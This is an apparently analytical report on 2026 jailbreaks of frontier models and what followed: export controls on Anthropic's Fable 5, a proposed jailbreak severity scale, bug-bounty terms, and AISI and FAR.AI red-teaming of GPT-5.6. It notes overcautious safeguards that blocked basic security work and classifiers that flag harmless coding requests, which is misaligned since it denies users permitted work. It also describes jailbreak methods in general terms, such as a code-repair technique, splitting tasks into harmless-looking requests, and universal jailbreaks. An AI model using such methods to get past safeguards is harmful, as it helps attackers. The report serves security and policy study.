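The letter relied on two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised that using software remotely, without receiving a copy, was not an export. Congress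 was considering a bill to bring remote access under the controls, which suggests lawmakers thought the department lacked that power.

Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the worry about foreign intelligence services had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do. But they knew of no precedent for using these provisions against every foreigner in every country. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, said the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

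Critics said the controls amounted to the licensing that the executive order had ruled out. But the order says only that its own section on frontier models does not authorise licensing, which left officials free to look for that authority in other laws.

A jailbreak of Fable 5 doesn't explain why the controls also covered Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only organisations vetted by Anthropic could use it, but officials had other worries about those organisations. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China.

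According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Semafor reported a further suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned this when they discussed the jailbreak. The jailbreak probably triggered controls that some officials already wanted, rather than being the only reason for them.

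### Did Anthropic refuse to fix it?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's side on X the day after the letter. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had got past the guardrails separating the public model from the full hacking abilities of Mythos, and that Amodei had refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said the administration then acted "reluctantly", and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety after lobbying for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

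Other officials were blunter. Bracy quotes one in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that another blamed the company's "recklessness". A senior official also said that the NSA had verified Amazon's findings, according to a retelling of Politico's report by the website We Got This Covered.

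Anthropic gave a very different account of that day. A person familiar with the company told Fortune that the warning came unexpectedly, with a 90-minute deadline. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Bloomberg journalists who saw the letter also found no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same flaws without any jailbreak. It also said that withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak would essentially stop all new releases by frontier developers.

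These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Officials could have spent hours on the phone and still set a 90-minute deadline. Anthropic did leave Fable 5 on sale until the letter came, because it thought the jailbreak was minor. But the fix that officials eventually accepted took more than two weeks, so Anthropic could hardly have produced it on the afternoon of 12 June, and the choice that day was in practice whether to withdraw the model.

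Whether Anthropic should have done so depends on how much capability the jailbreak gave an attacker. Anthropic later tested weaker models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all identified them. Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit one of the flaws. All eight other models Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. So on the evidence in Amazon's report, the capability gain was roughly zero.

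Those results don't rule out a larger gain on harder problems. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report, said the test code contained flaws that were already public or that the researchers had planted. Fable 5's extra ability doesn't matter for flaws that a weaker model can find. An attacker would want to use the jailbreak to find flaws that only a Mythos-class model could find, and it isn't publicly known whether Fable 5's classifiers would have stopped that. Anthropic is right that the report did not expose any ability unique to Mythos, but officials may reasonably have feared that the next person to try the jailbreak would look for harder flaws.

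The government says it did its own analysis but has not made the details public. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler named CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. Kessler also said the letter had not gone through interagency review, which the rules did not require.

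### The objection from defenders

Moussouris runs Luta Security and serves on a technical advisory committee to the Commerce Department. Anthropic had shared Amazon's report with her privately and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to fix it would make the model worse for defence. Defenders need a model that can repair a flaw, explain why the repair matters and help confirm that it works.

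A classifier would struggle with this. Suppose a programmer asks a model why an app crashes whenever somebody enters a very long name. The crash may be an ordinary bug or a flaw that lets an attacker take control of the computer. The programmer may not know which, and wants it fixed either way. To fix it, the model has to work out what is wrong, and an attacker with a copy of the code could use the same explanation.

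Moussouris had seen export rules go wrong in this way before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among dozens of countries on exports of weapons and dual-use technology, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it also covered people who reported software flaws or responded to break-ins. She was in the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for them.

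She also signed an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, organised the letter. Emerging Pictures' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models Could Undermine Digital Defense Efforts* gave an early count of 76 signatories. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 by 16 June. The signatories wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. They argued that it was therefore dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders.

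The letter's signatories also argued that the jailbreak had only enabled a security review of code, which they did not consider an offensive ability, according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. That goes too far, because anyone can download open-source code and look for flaws to exploit. The better argument is that attackers could already get the same help elsewhere. Moussouris noted that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report when they signed, so the letter is better evidence of what defenders lost than of how serious the jailbreak was.

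CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that, according to the signatories, Fable 5's safeguards blocked so much that security workers were joking about it on launch day. A model that refuses much basic security work isn't an especially valuable defensive tool. Defenders probably lost more when Anthropic switched off the less restricted Mythos 5 than they did from losing Fable 5.

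Some of the critics thought the government should have this kind of power but use it differently. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said restricting exports of frontier models might sometimes be justified, but only through a transparent process with consistent standards. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear law. Politicians abroad objected to the dependence on the US that the episode had exposed. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying and British hospitals were piloting.

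### The demand for unbreakable guardrails

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but talks stalled by Tuesday 16 June. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts said this was impossible, because all current models can be jailbroken in some way and there is no known technical fix. Anthropic had said much the same in its 12 June statement, and expected that somebody would eventually find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

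No frontier model would have met that standard. AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 was a broader failure than anything in Amazon's report, yet GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. Fable 5's underlying model was better at writing exploits, which could justify a stricter rule for it. But the jailbreaks alone don't explain such a large difference in treatment.

The officials eventually accepted something more modest. A US official told Axios that Anthropic's engineers arrived hoping to show that they had already solved the problem and were only making small adjustments. CAISI and the NSA found those changes inadequate, so Anthropic made more. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, reviewed the models' behaviour in detail with government specialists. The agency heads then each approved the changes in turn.

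On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's own from the controls. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, noted that Fable 5 stayed under the controls. The government thus cleared the version with fewer safeguards first, presumably because it knew who would be using it.

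On the same day, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not quite what the company considered optimal.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The model had been offline for almost three weeks, after less than four days on sale.

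### The new classifier

Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the few answers that get through may be too vague to help an attacker. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is consistent with CAISI's earlier objection to the first changes, because safeguards can be strong in general and still fail against one technique.

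The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. These requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic promised to reduce these errors over the following weeks, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Moussouris had correctly predicted that blocking the technique would make the model less useful for repairing code, but she was wrong if she meant that Anthropic could not block it.

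The fallback to Opus 4.8 also limits what the patch achieved. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could also find the flaws that Fable 5 found in Amazon's report. An attacker blocked from using Fable 5 might therefore get similar help with those flaws from Opus 4.8, unless its separate safeguards also blocked the request. The patch matters more for harder flaws, if the same technique would have worked on them.

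### What Anthropic promised the government

Anthropic published four commitments on 30 June:

- When a model significantly advances abilities that matter for national security, Anthropic will give the government early access to the model and its safeguards. Officials can test both before a broad release, with help from Anthropic's technical staff.
- When somebody finds a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, Anthropic will investigate quickly and tell the relevant agencies. It will also let them test the new safeguards, show them its threat reports before publication, and join the clearinghouse set up under the executive order.
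- Anthropic will create teams to work on shared research priorities and provide computing power for government tests.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a common, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic also began drafting a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

Anthropic's commitments go further than the executive order, which offered officials early access to models. Anthropic also promised access to the safeguards, the source of the trouble. If CAISI had found the code-repair technique during such a test, Anthropic could have fixed the weakness before anyone outside the company relied on the model. Access doesn't guarantee that testers will find such techniques, since the government had already helped red-team Fable 5 before its launch and that testing missed this one.

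They also had more force than the promises companies made at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that the controls were ending because Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, the department could bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. A developer could still legally decline to take part, but it would have to consider what had happened to Fable 5.

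### A quick patch and a robust safeguard

Amazon's researchers can't have tested the public model before 9 June, and Anthropic announced the finished classifier on 30 June. The repair therefore took at most three weeks, including the arguments, the government's tests and at least one rejected attempt. Training the classifier may have taken only a small part of that time. In 2025 Anthropic had aimed to strengthen its classifiers against new jailbreaks within days to weeks. It roughly met that aim here, though with far more staff and political pressure than an ordinary jailbreak report would bring.

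A fast repair gives attackers less time to use a known jailbreak. But the 99% figure covers one known technique, so it is poor evidence of how hard the next jailbreak will be to find. The same is true of OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5.5.

The repair may not have made the classifier better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. To take invented numbers, suppose the old system blocked 60% of attempts to use the technique and 2% of ordinary coding requests. Lowering the threshold might raise those figures to 99% and 6%. The technique would then mostly fail, but only because the system blocked more of everything that resembled it. A better classifier would block 99% of the attempts and still only 2% of ordinary requests.

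Anthropic trained a new classifier rather than only moving a threshold, but it did not say how much false positives had increased. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better detection and how much from a wider safety margin. A fair test of robustness would measure how long skilled testers take to jailbreak the updated system, as AISI does, and also report the false positive rate.

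## Scoring and reporting jailbreaks after June 2026

When US officials and Anthropic argued over Amazon's report, they had no common measure of how serious a jailbreak was. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) has provided such a measure for software flaws for nearly two decades, rating them from 0 to 10. In early July 2026, as Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a first draft of an equivalent system for cyber jailbreaks, which it was developing with Google, Microsoft and other partners.

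The same gap affected the June dispute over Pliny the Liberator's screenshots. Pliny also posted what was supposedly Fable 5's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic said a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack. The company reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had done this. Its July draft puts leaked system prompts out of scope because Anthropic publishes them itself.

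Outsiders had no good way to settle the argument, because only Anthropic had the logs. A screenshot doesn't prove which model wrote an answer, and Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a security practitioner's essay written after Anthropic's rebuttal, still used Pliny's claim as a concrete example of a jailbreak, though it called the jailbreak "alleged".

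The number of jailbreaks is also a poor measure of risk. While Fable 5 was offline, 0DIN, a bounty programme that pays researchers according to severity and impact, wrote that it already had 11 jailbreaks when one made headlines. If all 11 produced only textbook material, they would matter less than a single jailbreak that produced new exploits.

### How the scale works

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant three, a critical jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a low one.

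A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | The model does expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single software flaw | Many different tasks |
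| Ease of weaponization | The effort needed to turn a known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, and ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak might produce an exploit that few human experts could write, but only after days of work by someone who knows how the model behaves. It would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Unreliable answers reduce capability gain because the attacker needs expertise to check them. If a model lists fifty supposed flaws and only three are real, the attacker must be skilled enough to identify those three.

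The four scores add up to a total, which gives the provisional level. Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic in spirit, and that helps explain why adding makes sense. On a logarithmic scale, adding scores amounts to multiplying the quantities behind them:

log(a × b) = log(a) + log(b)

A jailbreak that gives twice as much help on three times as many tasks is, very roughly, six times as dangerous. Because these factors multiply, a jailbreak that gives no help should score zero, however broad or easy it is. If the factors were added instead, a famous prompt that makes a model recite hacking tutorials could be rated serious for its breadth, ease and discoverability. Anthropic therefore ends the scoring when the capability gain is zero and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

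*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is a CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, an old way of inserting commands into a database, is a CJS-0 because common tutorials already contain it.

The provisional level is a minimum. Anthropic may raise it if a single answer is dangerous enough by itself, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another. For example, a secret technique might work on only one flaw, but that flaw could be unknown to defenders and in software that half the world's companies use. The technique would score zero for both breadth and discoverability, so the total would understate the danger.

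Nobody may lower the level afterwards, which removes one easy way for a developer to play down an embarrassing finding. However, a score that is too high has to stand, and a developer who wants a low rating can still argue for low scores on the axes.

### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging component. Companies rushed to patch it after it became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model that month to find the flaw when no other tool or model can. The jailbreak would be severe because it gives the attacker a capability nobody else has.

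If somebody jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds the same flaw, the capability gain is zero, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell, and the jailbreak is a CJS-0. The model's behaviour is essentially the same in both cases, but the baseline, the set of tools an attacker could have used instead, has changed.

This is a sensible rule for judging the harm of one jailbreak. It also gives the answer Anthropic had wanted in June. Weaker models had matched Fable 5 on the examples in Amazon's report, so that jailbreak would have been rated informational, the same rating as the SQL injection tutorial.

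That rating would not have addressed the officials' concern about harder flaws. The draft is not fully clear on whether scorers should rate what a jailbreak has produced or what it could produce. Anthropic can raise a level when the rubric underestimates the risk, but someone must first test the technique on harder problems. A rating based only on the examples in the original report could be far too low.

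The choice of baseline matters just as much. Anthropic's draft counts scanners, public exploit frameworks and "comparable publicly deployed resources", and its earlier outline includes weaker AI models. It is less clear how to count models that have their own safeguards. Suppose two companies release equally capable models that can find flaws no other tool can. If a tester jailbreaks both, each company could point to the other's model and rate its own jailbreak as zero gain, even though attackers would have a new ability that neither model was supposed to give them. A stricter rule would count a rival model's abilities only if an ordinary user could get them without a jailbreak.

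Even under that rule, the capable model with the weakest safeguards would set the baseline for everyone. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports tests, done for the data company Scale AI, of models on 1,849 cyber misuse prompts. The leading open-weight model gave a forbidden answer 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model did so less than 16% of the time. As open-weight models improve, more jailbreaks of guarded models will fall to CJS-0. These lower scores would be accurate, because attackers would have less need of the guarded models, but they would not mean that anyone was safer.

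Rating jailbreaks against what other tools can do also makes ratings from different years hard to compare. A developer could report fewer severe jailbreaks in 2027 than in 2026 because its competitors had caught up, even if its safeguards had not improved. To show whether better safeguards or stronger competitors explained the drop, the developer would have to list the tools it compared against as well as the final severity level.

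### Who does the scoring

For now, developers grade jailbreaks of their own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue in their August 2026 critique of jailbreak reporting that this gives companies a reason to understate severity, because companies like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing. They also say that most grading rubrics are secret and inconsistent, so a top-severity finding at one company might attract little interest at another. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, and reports that even with those contacts, companies dispute severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

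Both support the CJS scale and want other developers to join. A published rubric at least lets an outside expert say which score looks wrong. They would add an appeal to an independent expert. If a company overruled that expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision, and the case would appear in published statistics.

Resilient Cyber accepts that it makes sense for the frontier developers to start the drafting, but warns that people will question the credibility of a scale owned by the companies it rates. It would prefer the developers to merge their work with that of an industry body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance. OWASP already has a draft, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which covers problems such as poisoned training data as well as jailbreaks. The essay's author is a founding member of that project, as are representatives of Anthropic,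 Google and Microsoft, so some of the same companies are helping to develop both scales.

The history of CVSS also suggests how a severity score can be misused. Organisations used it to decide which flaws to fix first, although it did not measure whether attackers were exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine was exposed. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing by CVSS severity alone was no better than picking flaws at random. The US government has since stopped basing its patching deadlines on CVSS.

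The four CJS axes also leave out whether anyone is using the jailbreak, though Anthropic considers this in its planned response. If a jailbreak were helping someone cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, for example, the company says it would start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

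Resilient Cyber's other objection is that the scale ignores where a model runs. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot is less dangerous than a jailbroken agent with control of a company's servers. This difference matters a great deal to a company deploying a model, but less for the misuse the CJS scale covers, because an attacker with a developer account can connect the model to whatever tools they like.

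### The scale in use

In September 2026 Anthropic used the scale in its system card for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, and reported that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak of Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. Its example of a critical jailbreak was one that is easy to find, easy to weaponize and universal, on a model that offers a large capability gain. A model could have several jailbreaks rated high and none rated critical, and the card did not give levels for individual findings.

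Some of those findings show how much the baseline matters. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic rejected one because it consisted of finding and patching a flaw, which Anthropic's policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that each looked harmless on their own. Six of these produced no working exploit. The other four did, including one for Log4Shell, but a weaker model supplied the critical steps each time.

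Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1's help, in which case the capability gain was zero. But it reported no comparison to test this, although in June it had run other models on Amazon's examples. If the weaker model would have failed alone, Fable 5.1 did add to what the testers could do, even though every answer it wrote was permitted.

There is little public evidence that other developers have adopted the CJS scale or that Anthropic has revised the draft. In November, Oathout and colleagues were still recommending a different method, which scores the user's request separately from the model's response. It also counts refusing legitimate work as a failure. The CJS scale does not penalize such refusals, so a developer could improve its ratings by blocking more harmless requests.

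### How findings reach developers

A severity rating is useful only if the developer hears about the jailbreak. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks as of August 2026, and the terms varied considerably.

| Channel | Who can report | What the reporter may publish | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | The finding, once the timing is agreed with Anthropic | None |
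| Anthropic, biology | Accepted applicants who sign a secrecy agreement | Only that the programme exists and that they took part, unless Anthropic consents | Up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak |
| OpenAI, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accepted applicants who sign a secrecy agreement | No findings, unless OpenAI consents | Bounty |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI | Jailbreaks excluded from their disclosure programmes | Not applicable | None |

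After the export controls, Anthropic opened the cyber programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Researchers need no secrecy agreement and may report a jailbreak to other developers whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which covers biology, has much stricter terms. Participants get free access to the guarded model, but Anthropic decides payments at its sole discretion using an internal rubric, and participants may not disclose jailbreaks even after Anthropic has fixed them.

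Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this difference to outside pressure rather than to the severity of the risks. The timing supports them, but there is also a case for more secrecy in biology, where a leaked jailbreak could help somebody make a weapon before the developer reacts. That argument justifies silence until there is a fix, but it is a much weaker reason to keep a general description secret forever.

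Secrecy agreements also make it harder to fix a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. Under the current terms, it is unclear whether a researcher who reports one to Anthropic may warn OpenAI. Governments may not hear of it either. Because the CJS scale gives a lower discoverability score to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, a secrecy agreement can also lower the jailbreak's rating. This is partly fair, since fewer attackers will learn the technique, but others can still find it independently, and may do so easily if it was easy to find the first time.

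Some researchers avoid these programmes. When OpenAI offered a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, many commenters on the technology forum Hacker News objected that they would have to stay silent and would have no recourse if the company rejected their work. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, questioned why anybody would sign such an agreement to tell a company about its flaws, especially when they might not get paid. A researcher who won't sign can either keep quiet or post the jailbreak publicly, where attackers can use it before the developer has a fix.

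Google says it leaves jailbreaks out of its programme because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it asks users to report bad answers through the product instead. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they could either mark an answer as unsafe, which got no acknowledgement, or fill in a legal complaint, which came with no promise of action. Neither route let them describe the method that had produced the answer.

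They also dispute Google's reason, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 took at most three weeks, which supports their view for known techniques. Google has a better case if it means the underlying weakness, which no developer has removed. But good reports of how that weakness shows up would still help developers work on it, even if solving it takes years.

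The bounty rules at SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, direct reports of model problems to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to that address and received only an automated reply. The report included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits explains some of this silence, because a record of a known danger could help a plaintiff prove negligence. Legal scholars warned of that incentive in 2024. OpenAI supported a bill to limit liability for mass harm in April 2026 before backing away from it. Its support shows that at least one company cares about liability, but not that any company ignored a jailbreak report because of it.

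### Proposals for a clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to accept reports all year, publish their rubrics and limit secrecy agreements to dangerous answers and full prompts. Their proposal would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period, and would also let them tell governments and other affected developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, already has an agreement that lets its members share such information, but the public can't see how much they use it.

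For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. (The clearinghouse in President Trump's June order deals with flaws in ordinary software.) A researcher would prove their identity and submit a jailbreak, which the clearinghouse would grade with help from outside specialists. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the developers limited time to fix the problem. Afterwards the researcher could publish and collect a developer-funded bounty. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

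The template for handling jailbreak reports is CERT/CC, a centre at the Software Engineering Institute that has coordinated repairs of software flaws since 1988. Jailbreaks should be easier to handle than software flaws in one respect, because a developer can update a classifier on its own servers without waiting for millions of customers to install a patch. Open-weight models are the exception, since nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. If the same jailbreak worked on one of these, publishing it could still help attackers even after the other developers had finished their repairs.

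A clearinghouse would also hold working jailbreaks for many models, which would make it an attractive target for thieves, and it would need money from the companies it graded. But it could run each jailbreak's tasks on the same set of rival models and public tools, so that no developer chose its own baseline.

A first version of the reporting route already exists. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to FLARE-AI, open-source software that researchers at six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released in July 2026. The tool sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's process. Researchers can use it without signing a developer's secrecy agreement, but developers can still choose whether to take part.

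## How the leading models compared in summer 2026

Two new kinds of evidence about how well the leading models resisted jailbreaks became public in July 2026. On 9 July, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public with a system card that described AISI's attacks on its safeguards. On 29 July, FAR.AI published a comparison of four companies' models under the same attacks. The results for GPT-5.6 seem to conflict, since AISI broke its safeguards in every round of testing and FAR.AI never did.

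### GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, of which Sol is the most capable. It had been in a limited preview since 26 June. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had spent several weeks finding and fixing weaknesses in its safeguards.

OpenAI reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Some of that increase probably comes from a wider safety margin. OpenAI warned that harmless users would notice more friction, and it let them retry a blocked request on a less capable model. It published the share of dangerous material that its monitor catches but not a false-positive rate for cyber, so outsiders can't tell how much of the tenfold increase comes from better detection.

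The model itself also follows the cyber policy more closely. On difficult cases from real traffic, OpenAI reports a score of 98.1% for Sol and 92.8% for GPT-5.5, or about three quarters fewer errors. But when OpenAI tested general jailbreaks with the classifiers switched off, Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. Training seems to have made Sol better at applying the policy without making it much harder to jailbreak. Any large gain in robustness would therefore have to come from the classifiers and other safeguards around the model.

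The main addition there was a set of classifiers that read the model's internal activity. OpenAI's June card reports that the combined system caught 81.6% of high-risk cyber material on the company's difficult test set. The July card reports 80.6%, so two more weeks of repairs did not improve the score. A repair aimed at one newly discovered jailbreak might not affect the borderline cases in the test set.

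### The search for universal jailbreaks

OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million, more than most criminals could spend on finding a single jailbreak.

Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked the safeguards for more than a month from 3 June, with nearly the same grey-box access as AISI. Several had worked with OpenAI on earlier launches and already knew its policies. OpenAI says that before launch it mitigated everything they found.

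OpenAI describes "several rounds" of testing with AISI, in which AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI changed the system in response. Some of AISI's universal jailbreaks worked on long agent tasks, including finding flaws and writing exploits. These jailbreaks did not appear to lower the model's scores on public hacking benchmarks.

OpenAI says AISI often needed just hours, but does not give the number of rounds or how long each one took. AISI had needed six hours for GPT-5.5 in April, so these results provide no evidence that the newer safeguards took longer to break. An increase in time from one round to the next would have been good evidence of progress, and OpenAI would have had a strong reason to publish it.

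It is also less certain that OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks AISI found than that it fixed what the private testers found. OpenAI says only that it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported by launch. It doesn't report a final round in which AISI tried and failed to jailbreak the model.

AISI's experts seem to have done better than the automated search, whose best universal jailbreak solved only 10% of the CyberGym tasks even before the final fixes. The comparison is rough because OpenAI doesn't give AISI's success rate on CyberGym, and the two attacked different versions of the system. Still, a developer that relied on automated search alone would probably have thought its safeguards much stronger than they were.

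### Why OpenAI released it anyway

OpenAI's first reason is that Sol did not reach "Critical", the highest level in its risk framework. A model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out a novel attack on such a target when given only the goal. OpenAI had Sol work for days on widely used, well-defended software, including browsers. Sol found credible flaws and built parts of exploits, but it never built a complete exploit.

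That result is limited evidence about attacks on weaker targets. OpenAI's threat model also includes small groups that attack many poorly defended systems at once, and the company acknowledges that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 improved significantly at work that could help such groups. Sol completed AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5 in the original test. Neither Sol nor the earlier models faced active defenders in the simulation. A criminal with a working universal jailbreak might be able to attack poorly defended systems with a model that can't defeat a hardened browser.

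OpenAI also argues that broad access helps defenders more than attackers for now, because its models are better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. It expects this advantage to shrink as offensive abilities improve. Tests by the AI security company Irregular partly support this argument. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges that involved finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current products, and Irregular judged its offensive abilities equal to GPT-5.5's or slightly stronger. Since GPT-5.5 was already on sale, an attacker who jailbroke Sol might gain fairly little on this kind of work. AISI's simulation suggests a larger gain, but it gave each model only ten attempts, so the result could owe a lot to chance.

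The argument that access helps defenders is stronger for some kinds of access than for others. A small company that wants to check its own code benefits from a public model, while a professional who needs working exploits can apply for vetted access. OpenAI's policy roughly follows this division. But a defender benefits from a fix only after installing it, and many organisations are slow to do so.

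Another reason is that severe harm requires many successful steps, and OpenAI has put safeguards throughout that process. It told preview users that no single safeguard is enough against a determined attacker. This reasoning is persuasive for narrow jailbreaks but much weaker for the ones AISI found that worked over long tasks. Against those, OpenAI relies mainly on account review to detect the attacker, and AISI's published results don't show how quickly that would happen.

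OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model. It aims to make them hard to find and to fix them quickly, so it planned to keep running automated attacks after launch and set up a rapid response team. A company that waited until AISI found nothing might never release a capable model. But OpenAI could have set a less strict requirement, such as that AISI need several days rather than hours to find a universal jailbreak, and it published no such threshold.

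### FAR.AI's comparison

FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. According to its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard*, the team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

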